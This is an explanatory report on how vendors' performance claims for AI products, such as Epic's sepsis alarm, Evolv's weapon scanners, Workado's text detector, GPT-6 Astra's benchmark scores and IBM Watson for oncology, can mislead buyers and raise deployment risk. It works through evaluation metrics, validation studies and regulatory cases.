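# How vendors' claims about AI capability affect the risks of deployment

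## What a capability claim is and where it enters a deployment decision

A capability claim is a vendor's statement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do or how well it does it. The claim may be a website slogan or an error rate given to one decimal place. The vendor is the company that sells the system, whether or not it built the underlying model. The deployer is the organisation that buys and uses the system, such as a hospital, school district or city government. Deployers seldom see how a product works inside, so when they decide how far to rely on it, much of what they know comes from vendors' claims.

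American hospitals give a good picture of how much AI comes from outside. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the 2025 American Hospital Association survey on information technology, weighting them to represent the country. They found that 81% of hospitals used AI of some kind. Predictive AI, which estimates the chance of an event such as a patient's return to hospital, was in use at 69%. Generative AI, which produces text, was in use at 77%, most often to write up a consultation from a recording. The hospitals that used each type reported these sources:

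| Source of the models | Users of predictive AI | Users of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the hospital's electronic records system | 74% | 61% |
| Third-party developer | 68% | 85% |
| The hospital itself | 55% | 29% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a hospital could tick several boxes. The bottom row probably overstates how much hospitals build, since Richwine and colleagues think most "self-developed" AI is commercial models that hospitals have modified, for instance by writing their own prompts. The survey counts hospitals, not patients or decisions, so it doesn't show what share of care depends on bought models.

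Hospitals adopted generative AI quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI built into their records system in 2024. By 2025 the share was 61%. In 2024, about two thirds of hospitals with predictive models had checked most or all of them for accuracy on their own data. Hospitals that used any AI reported on average more than nine of the sixteen uses listed in the 2025 survey, and how well the product performs is a separate question for each use.

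### Belief and risk

The European Commission's *Article 3*, from the European Union's AI Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Deployment risk is that combination for one system in one place, given the deployer's safeguards. A weak tool can pose little risk. If the nurses on a ward know that their alarm misses half the cases and examine every patient anyway, a missed alert does little harm. The same alarm becomes dangerous if the ward's managers believe that it catches nearly everything and stop the examinations.

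The nurses have a calibrated belief, one that matches, on average, the performance later observed. The idea comes from statistics. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest test of a model's calibration, which is whether its average estimated probability equals the share of people who turn out to have the condition. The paper uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a later group of 894 women, doctors found 23% more cancers than the model's estimates implied.

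A buyer's expectations can be compared with results in the same way. A hospital that expects a tool to catch 80% of cases, but finds that it catches 60%, has overestimated it by 20 percentage points, an error that hurts patients. Underestimating tools also does harm, because a buyer who discounts every claim will pass over tools that would have helped or pay for checks that catch nothing.

### From a test result to an outcome

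A capability claim can affect people who never hear it. The path has five steps:

1. Somebody tests the system on a particular set of data and obtains a result.
2. The vendor turns the result into a sales statement, in a brochure, a tender document or a conversation.
3. The buyer forms a belief about how the system will perform on its own premises.
4. The deployer decides whether to use the system, for what, and with which safeguards.
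5. The system runs, and patients, pupils or other members of the public live with its errors.

The belief at step three can be wrong even if nobody lies. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sorts 283 reported failures of AI and data-driven systems by cause, and one of its categories is failure of communication. Engineers who know a model's limits are separated from the customer by managers, who translate technical work for business leaders, and then by salespeople. A qualification can be lost at any handover. The paper warns that the resulting "unearned trust" may lead buyers to rely on a product more than they should. Its cases come from press reports and academic papers, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that misleading advertising could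 become a substantial source of risk, which is also not a measurement of how often it causes harm.

A school security case shows all the later steps. Evolv Technologies sells AI-powered scanners that check people for weapons as they enter, and more than 800 American schools had them. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, the company advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The labour claim is a claim about safeguards, since a school that believes it will plan for fewer staff at the entrance. In October 2022 somebody stabbed a student with a seven-inch knife that a scanner had reportedly missed. School officials then raised the sensitivity setting, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Evolv later advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless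 items by hand, which, in the FTC's view, made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was meant to improve on.

These are allegations that no court weighed, because the FTC filed its complaint together with an agreed order. They also do not establish whether an ordinary metal detector would have found that knife, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from the claim. The FTC did not need to establish this, because the test in its policy statement on deception (FTC 1983) is whether a practice is likely to mislead.

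### One thousand patients

Performance claims use different measures, and a tool can look excellent on one and poor on another. In a hypothetical example, a hospital screens 1,000 patients for a disease that 50 of them have. Its tool has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of patients with the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of those without it unflagged.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
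|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raises an alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Tool stays silent | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A doctor who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, which here is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. The other 95 alerts are false, even though the tool handles nine in ten healthy people correctly, because healthy people outnumber ill people by nineteen to one. A tenth of the 950 healthy people (95) is more than four fifths of the 50 ill people (40).

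PPV therefore depends on the population as well as the tool. Among the women Van Calster and colleagues studied, nearly half the tumours were malignant. At the threshold doctors commonly use, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer. Its PPV was about 72%, far above the invented tool's, although its specificity was only about 64%.

The tool's accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is (40 + 855) / 1,000, or 89.5%. A tool that never raised an alert would classify all 950 healthy patients correctly and score 95%, but it would miss every case of the disease. The rarer the condition, the easier it is to beat a working tool's accuracy by calling everyone low risk.

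Many systems give each patient a score instead of a plain yes or no. A common summary of such scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. If the invented tool only alerts or doesn't alert, its AUROC is 0.85, counting a tie as half. The tool that never alerts gets 0.5, which shows that it ranks patients no better than chance.

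The AUROC also has a limitation: it depends only on the order of the scores, not on whether the probabilities are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The AUROC would stay at 0.91, but doctors who trusted the new numbers would advise even a woman at extremely high risk against the more extensive operation. Van Calster and colleagues add that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful.

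A tool's usefulness depends on what follows an alert. The usual ADNEX threshold implies that doctors would accept performing the more extensive operation on up to nine patients who don't need it for each one who does. By that standard, 95 false alerts for 40 true ones would be well worth accepting. If instead an alert led to a treatment that hurt a healthy person as much as it helped an ill one, the same tool would do more harm than good. A vendor can report the sensitivity and specificity it measured, but the deployer has to work out how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

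Loose wording can make a figure almost useless. The 50% "false alarm rate" at the school with the Evolv scanner might mean that half of all alarms were false, or that the scanner stopped half of the pupils who carried nothing dangerous. If two of 1,000 pupils carry knives and the scanner detects both, there are two false alarms on the first reading and 499 on the second.

### False, vague, misleading and misplaced claims

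Some claims are false. Raji and colleagues cite ScaleFactor, a start-up that said its AI could replace accountants for small businesses. Former employees said dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand, and some customers said they received books full of errors.

Puffery is praise too vague for anyone to test, such as "revolutionary" or "best in class". The FTC generally leaves it alone, reasoning that ordinary buyers do not take it seriously, but whether a phrase counts as puffery depends on context. When a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the agency refused to treat the phrase as puffery because it appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and would make buyers more likely to believe them. AI marketing mixes puffery with testable claims in much the same way, and a buyer may end up firmly believing something that no single sentence in the brochure supports.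 IBM sold Watson to hospitals as a cure for health care's ills, while Raji and colleagues describe it as a product that may well have managed certain specific tasks.

A true statement misleads when the vendor leaves out something the buyer needs to read it correctly. "95% accurate" would be true of the tool that never alerts. The FTC treats such an omission as deceptive if it is material, meaning likely to affect the buyer's choice, and fine print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline. The confidence threshold was a detail of this kind when Amazon sold its face recognition service, Rekognition, to American police forces. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran the service at its default setting, and it falsely matched 28 members of Congress to photos in a mugshot database. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%. Yet its own sales material had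 used 80% or 85%, as Raji and colleagues recount, and the advice to raise it was in manuals that users did not read. At least one police customer said it had not known it needed to change the setting.

The hardest claims for a buyer to catch are those that are true, but for a different use of the product. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), the figure was a real result from students in Norway who had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it did very well on academic text. Workado offered it mainly for marketing copy and other everyday prose, and for the output of several AI systems besides ChatGPT, without testing it on either. The students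 had also published results for non-academic text, where the model's accuracy was at most 74.5%.

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) discuss this gap as a question of external validity, which is whether evidence extends to the people, times, circumstances and workflows in which an organisation will use the system. Their example is a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Good results against the judgement of eye specialists support the claim that the system can detect the disease in such photographs, but not yet the claim that it can guide referrals at a particular clinic, where image quality and patients may differ. On this view, it is not enough for a buyer to check that a figure is correct, because validity depends on both the claim and the use.

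Under the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission sets it out, "performance" means a system's ability to achieve its "intended purpose", which includes the uses specified in the vendor's promotional and sales materials. If a firm advertises a detector for use on marketing copy, the detector's performance therefore depends on how well it works on marketing copy, whatever text the developers tested it on.

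Even the FTC confused accuracy with sensitivity in the Workado case. In its April 2025 press release, it put the tool's accuracy on general-purpose text at "just 53 percent", but according to its own complaint, 53.2% was the tool's sensitivity, the share of AI-written text that it detected.

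## How a performance figure is produced and why it can mislead a buyer

Two teams can test the same product honestly and report very different figures. An unusually well-documented case is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, one of the largest sellers of electronic records software to American hospitals, includes the alarm in its software. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested that version on their own hospital's patients and got 0.63.

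Someone has to make several choices before a test can produce a number, and each choice can change the result. A gap like this can therefore arise without a mistake on either side.

| Choice | Effect on the figure |
|---|---|
| What counts as a true case, and from when | Defining cases by what doctors did tends to raise the figure, because the patients they missed drop out of the test |
| Which patients the test includes | Adding many people who are plainly well raises the AUROC and the specificity, but adds no correct alerts |
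| Whether the test scores whole hospital stays or single predictions | Scoring whole stays usually gives a higher AUROC and PPV |
| The alert threshold | A lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, while the AUROC stays the same |
| Exclusions | Leaving out cases that the tool could not score raises the sensitivity |
| Which results reach the public | Holding back poor results raises the average |

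### The first version at Michigan

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. According to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, the company built it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour from the data in a patient's record, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan chose six, within the range of five to eight that Epic suggested.

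Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 stays at the hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The study's counts give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

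The alarm caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were correct, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the patients it caught. Only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics, and an alarm could make the most difference for these patients.

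In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the discrepancy to two decisions Epic made when developing the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and accepted diagnostic codes only where the record also showed inflammation and organ dysfunction. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little clinical use, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

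### When doctors' decisions define the disease

Epic's definition of sepsis can make a model look more accurate than it is in two ways. First, doctors sometimes miss sepsis, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised will probably have no billing code for it. The evaluation then counts that patient as healthy, so the model isn't penalised for failing to raise an alarm. Second, a doctor who suspects sepsis often orders a blood test before ordering antibiotics. If the evaluation dates sepsis from the antibiotics, the blood test order is already in the record, and the model can predict the antibiotics partly from the doctor's own suspicion.

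An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget in 2021 that the model's purpose was "to identify early the harder to recognize patients" whom clinicians might otherwise miss. Cases that count only if clinicians recognized them are a poor test of whether the model finds such patients.

Timing makes a large difference to the performance figure even when everyone agrees on who had sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at ten o'clock and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model's score jumps at a quarter past ten, and at noon the patient meets the formal criteria. A tester who counts every score up to noon will record a success with nearly two hours' warning, while one who stops at ten will record a miss, because the doctor already suspected sepsis when the alert came.

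Kamran and colleagues measured this effect at Michigan using 77,582 hospital stays. They kept the model and the definition of sepsis fixed and changed only which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those that also came before clinicians first ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

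The first AUROC is higher than any Epic reported, and the last is slightly worse than chance. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model did badly before these orders partly because it uses antibiotics as an input.

The bottom row is a harsh test, though. The first order was most often for lactate, a blood test, and ordering it doesn't prove that a doctor had recognised sepsis. Early predictions also have less data to use, with a median of 22 orders in the record at that point, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so a good part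 of Epic's drop probably reflects how hard early prediction is for any model. The study shows how far timing can move an AUROC, but it didn't repeat Epic's own test, so it doesn't show how much of Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 came from timing.

In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model with different clinical workflows and published on its benefits for patient outcomes. Two Epic clinicians had already written in a company blog post, *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), that two customers, Prisma and North Oaks, saw improvements in sepsis mortality. Patient outcomes are a fair thing to cite, because hospitals buy an alarm to save lives. But a hospital that installs an alarm often trains staff and reorganises care at the same time, and the two clinicians give much of the credit to the "robust clinical workflows" around the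 models. Lower mortality after installation therefore doesn't show that the predictions were good, unless the study can separate their effect from that of the other changes.

Even when timing is not in dispute, a model's measured performance can depend on which respectable definition of sepsis is used. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the alarm, which Epic released in 2022, on 198,494 encounters (single visits or stays) in the Mass General Brigham hospital system. The model ran silently, so its scores could not influence treatment. Its AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that the US government uses for hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. Under Sepsis-3, the consensus definition that researchers commonly use and on which the hospitals had trained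 their copy of the model, it was 0.89.

A vendor could truthfully quote the performance figure for any of these sepsis definitions. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 under the quality-reporting definition to 5,832 under Sepsis-3, and the definition with the highest AUROC did not have the most reliable alerts. At every threshold, a larger share of alerts was correct under Sepsis-3, largely because more patients met that definition.

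### Easy patients and hard ones

An AUROC also depends on which patients without sepsis are in the test. It is easy to rank a patient with sepsis above one with a sprained wrist, but hard to rank the same patient above an inpatient who has a fever but not sepsis. The same tool will therefore score higher on a test that includes many patients with minor injuries.

In the Mass General Brigham data, 68% of the encounters were emergency department visits after which the patient went home. Only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis, and the AUROC among them was 0.92. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.75. A hospital that wants a sepsis alarm for its inpatients would do better to plan around 0.75 than the overall 0.89.

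Differences between hospitals have the same effect. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of version 1 at nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggest this is because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very sick.

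### Epic's figures against everyone else's

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 studies that tested Epic's predictive models outside the company. It pooled the results for each model and compared them with the figures in Epic's own documentation.

| Model | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside studies | Lowest and highest result | Outside studies |
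|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 7 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 5 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 |

The deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient on a ward will die or need intensive care, performed almost exactly as Epic reported. So did the intensive care model, although only one hospital system tested it. A buyer who discounted all of Epic's figures by the same amount would have underestimated both models.

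One of the largest gaps is for sepsis. Two of the three studies behind the pooled 0.65 are from Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so they are not independent. But the third is the nine-hospital study, in which performance at every hospital was below Epic's range.

The end-of-life index predicts death, so disagreement over who was ill cannot explain the gap between Epic's figure of 0.89 and the lower results in three studies. Differences in the patients studied explain some of it. Two of the studies included only people with cancer and found 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered more than 215,000 adults aged 65 or over and found 0.82, which is closer to Epic's figure.

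Patel and colleagues also list the readmission model among those that fell short. The evidence for that seems weak, since the difference is only 0.03 and the two confidence intervals, as printed, meet at 0.73. The lowest result, 0.51, came from 467 patients receiving antibiotics outside hospital. The same model scored between 0.72 and 0.76 at three Duke University hospitals.

The spread within each row matters more to a buyer than the average. For each of the five models with more than one study, Patel and colleagues estimate that at least 93% of the variation between results comes from real differences between sites or studies rather than chance. A hospital that expected 0.79 from the deterioration index could have got 0.63 or 0.85.

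Publication bias may also have distorted the outside figures. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers are less likely to publish poor results, and their review left out abstracts, preprints and papers without an AUROC. Both would make the pooled figures too high, which would mean Epic's models did even worse than the table suggests. The bias could also run the other way, since journal editors may find a famous product's failure more interesting than its success. Vendors have a simpler incentive to publish their best results, and a company that tested its product at ten hospitals could publish only the best three without reporting anything false.

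Epic replied to the review in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Its spokesperson said that most of the studies had tested first-generation models and that researchers had since validated the current sepsis model at four health systems. The spokesperson added that Epic advises customers to validate and adapt its models locally. Epic's 2021 blog post supports this last claim, since Epic wrote there that predictive models need tuning and that it gave every health system a tool for checking the sepsis model on its own patients. Most of the studies did test first-generation models, but old models can stay in use for a long time. In August 2025, almost three years after version 2 came out, Epic said that more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 used version 2.

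### A figure that held up

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the validation that Epic's spokesperson mentioned. Andrew Wong was also the first author of the critical 2021 study. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2 at three sites, which the researchers learned from two Epic employees in a video meeting. They then measured an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 over 227,091 encounters at four health systems.

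Two changes probably helped the figures agree. Epic had trained the new version on Sepsis-3, and the four health systems judged it by Sepsis-3, so developer and testers now meant roughly the same thing by sepsis. Each system had also tuned the model on its own past patients, so the study does not show how the model performs as delivered.

On the same encounters, version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The top of that range is higher than any figure in Epic's original claim and far above the 0.63 from 2021. This study used a different definition of sepsis and included emergency department visits, so version 1's better result is another sign that scores depend heavily on how a model is tested. Version 2 still beat version 1 at every site and on every measure.

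The agreement on AUROC gives little indication of what it is like to work with the alarm. To compare the four systems, Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each so that the alarm caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
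| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per prediction, over four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of alerts were correct there than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

**PPV per stay and per prediction.** The two PPV rows describe the same alarm. The first gives the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis. The second gives the share of scores above the threshold that were followed by sepsis within four hours. The second measure counts a correct warning that came ten hours early as false, so it doesn't show that 98% of alerts concerned people who never had sepsis. When Wong and colleagues lengthened the window to the rest of the stay, the PPV per prediction rose to between 13% and 26%. Still, staff see alerts one at a time, and depending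 on the hospital, there were 24 to 69 scores above the threshold for each one followed by sepsis within four hours.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) explains why scoring by stay makes a model look better. The researchers tested version 2, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. When they scored by stay, they took each sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. This leaves out any false alarms that sepsis patients set off earlier. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave quickly, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so there was little time for false alarms about them.

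The AUROC at Tufts was 0.86 when scored by hospital stay but 0.62 when scored by individual prediction, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24. Many hospitals let staff mute the alarm for a patient after an alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to chance, apparently because muting after early false alarms silenced later, useful ones.

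These losses are much larger than those Wong and colleagues found, where the AUROC over four hours was still 0.75 to 0.86. The Tufts team used the untuned model, an eight-hour window and a different way of averaging over time, so it is hard to say which result another hospital should expect. Tuttle and colleagues say that scoring by prediction depends on such choices and is harder to interpret clinically.

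The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases than it expected, and nothing on the screen would have shown why. Epic suggests starting at 25, according to Tuttle and colleagues, and leaves the final choice to each hospital.

A study of the deterioration index at Yale New Haven, which Patel and colleagues include in their review, shows how sensitivity and PPV depend on the alert threshold. At a threshold of 41, the index caught 50% of the patients who deteriorated, and 6% of its alerts were correct. At 54, it caught 24%, and 14% of its alerts were correct. The AUROC was 0.80 at both thresholds because it summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. A sales sheet that combined the 50% sensitivity at 41 with the 14% PPV at 54 would describe performance that a hospital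 could not get at any single threshold.

In the first hour of care, Version 2 does not give reliable scores until the results of a complete blood count are in. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If those patients count as missed, the alarm's sensitivity was about 42% at Michigan, not 60%, and about 54% at Emory. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that staff didn't need an alarm. But a manager who assumes the 60% covers everyone who arrives with sepsis will expect too much.

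The new test still relies partly on doctors' actions to define the disease. The study's version of Sepsis-3 requires a clinician to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone overlooked still counts as not having it. The alarm was also live during the study, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then made the patient a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived, and that the hospitals had already used version 1 alerts.

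Version 1 had done poorly when tested only on predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The new version did much better on this test, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. This is the best evidence that Epic improved the product and not just the way it was measured.

### One model, two set-ups

A general-purpose model's score also depends on how the tester runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with another.

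The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to its task and controls what the model can carry over from one step to the next. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The adapter affected the score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, but 62.7% without the adapter at maximum effort (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*).

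OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many people compared this with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin notes that Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The like-for-like improvement is still huge, but it is 55 percentage points rather than 92. Constantin also reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch, so a buyer who copied the figures on the first day may have kept some that were out of date.

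The gap has since narrowed but not closed. The later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

The higher scores are legitimate. ARC Prize ran both tests of GPT-6 Astra and published both results, and the 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. The standard harness treats every model alike, which suits comparisons between models. The adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can do with software designed for it, so a company that uses the model through such software may reasonably care more about the adapter score. But a hospital that buys a note-writing tool from another firm gets that firm's harness, and neither score was measured with it.

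## How sales claims reached buyers of IBM Watson for cancer care

IBM's question-answering system Watson became famous in 2011 for beating Ken Jennings, a champion of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* The contest had nothing to do with medicine, but the next day IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance and law. According to Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM’s Watson?*, customers began asking for their own Watson while IBM had almost nothing to sell them.

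David Ferrucci, the scientist behind Watson, had warned his colleagues to be careful what they promised. His team had built Watson to spot word patterns and predict answers for one game, and he thought it might fail a second-grade reading test. His warning "wasn't the marketing message," he told Lohr. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recommended starting with a narrow task, such as predicting who would react badly to a particular drug. He recalls being told that he didn't understand.

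IBM chose cancer treatment instead, and worked on two products that are easy to confuse:

| | Oncology Expert Advisor | Watson for Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | MD Anderson Cancer Center, Houston | Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, New York |
| Users | None outside internal tests | Hospitals on five continents |
| Who paid | MD Anderson, about $62 million | Each hospital, $200 to $1,000 per patient |
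| End | IBM withdrew support in September 2016 | IBM shelved it at the end of 2020 |

### The quiz and the advertising

IBM spent many millions of dollars promoting Watson over the next few years. Its television advertisements showed Watson chatting with Serena Williams and Bob Dylan. From 2014, IBM could take prospective clients to an "immersion room" in Manhattan, where they sat in the dark while graphics flashed across curved screens, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Language Log's *Ouch*.

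Much of this was puffery, but it still influenced what specialists expected. Oncologists at the University of North Carolina's medical school, which worked with IBM on a separate tool for cancer genetics, had seen the quiz and assumed that Watson was an answer machine. Norman Sharpless, who then headed the school's cancer centre, told Lohr that the two sides talked past each other for about a year.

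### MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor

The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. The Advisor was supposed to read patients' records alongside the medical literature and suggest treatments, so that oncologists elsewhere could offer care as good as MD Anderson's. When the partners announced the project in October 2013, they linked it to a "mission to eradicate cancer", according to Fierce Biotech's *Clouded by MD Anderson audit, IBM Watson unveils new partnerships*. MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* blames both partners for inflating expectations. Also in 2013, IBM gave Forbes the impression that doctors would be using Watson with patients within months.

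The project began with one group of leukaemias, expanded to five more types after eight months and added lung cancer two years later. The trade publication CIO reports that MD Anderson extended IBM's contract twelve times. IBM received almost $40 million, and most of the rest went to the consultancy PwC.

The University of Texas System audited the spending and published the results in January 2017. Dworetzky (2017), in *MD Anderson puts IBM Watson project on hold*, lists the main findings. The auditors reviewed six contracts, worth $51.4 million, that MD Anderson had awarded without competition. Two of them, worth about $41.7 million, lacked the required formal justification. The project had never gone through the centre's IT approval process, and MD Anderson had paid invoices in full whether or not the contractors had delivered what they agreed to. The technology news site Ars Technica adds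 that some fees were just below the threshold for governing board approval. The centre had also spent donations before receiving them, which left the project with an $11.59 million deficit.

Following these purchasing rules would have tested IBM's claims as well as guarding against waste and favouritism. Competitive bidding would have let MD Anderson compare IBM's promises with other companies'. The centre's IT staff could have asked how Watson was going to read its records. The project later stalled on this problem, when MD Anderson moved in 2016 to records software from Epic, the company behind the sepsis alarm, and nobody adapted the Advisor to it. Paying only for completed work would have forced someone to determine what Watson could already do.

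Lynda Chin, who led the project, told the auditors that it was research, not an IT project. The university's chancellor, William McRaven, defended the payments on similar grounds, arguing that research goals shift and often make the original deliverables moot. He conceded that the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised goals. Research does change direction and sometimes fails, but in 2013 the public had heard about a tool that would soon help patients, not an experiment.

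Chin described the practical obstacles in *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a September 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, published in Scientific American. Her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to process the abbreviations, errors and shorthand in medical records. She also thought that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to reveal patterns that would significantly improve care.

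As of September 2016, doctors were not using the Advisor to treat patients, and nobody had piloted it outside MD Anderson. IBM and the university agreed that it was not ready for patients. Its errors therefore hurt nobody, but MD Anderson lost money and four years of work.

Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017) prints IBM's full reply, in which IBM said that the audit had assessed procurement practices, not the value or functionality of the system. This is correct, and the auditors warned against reading their report as a judgment of the technology, which a consultant was reviewing separately.

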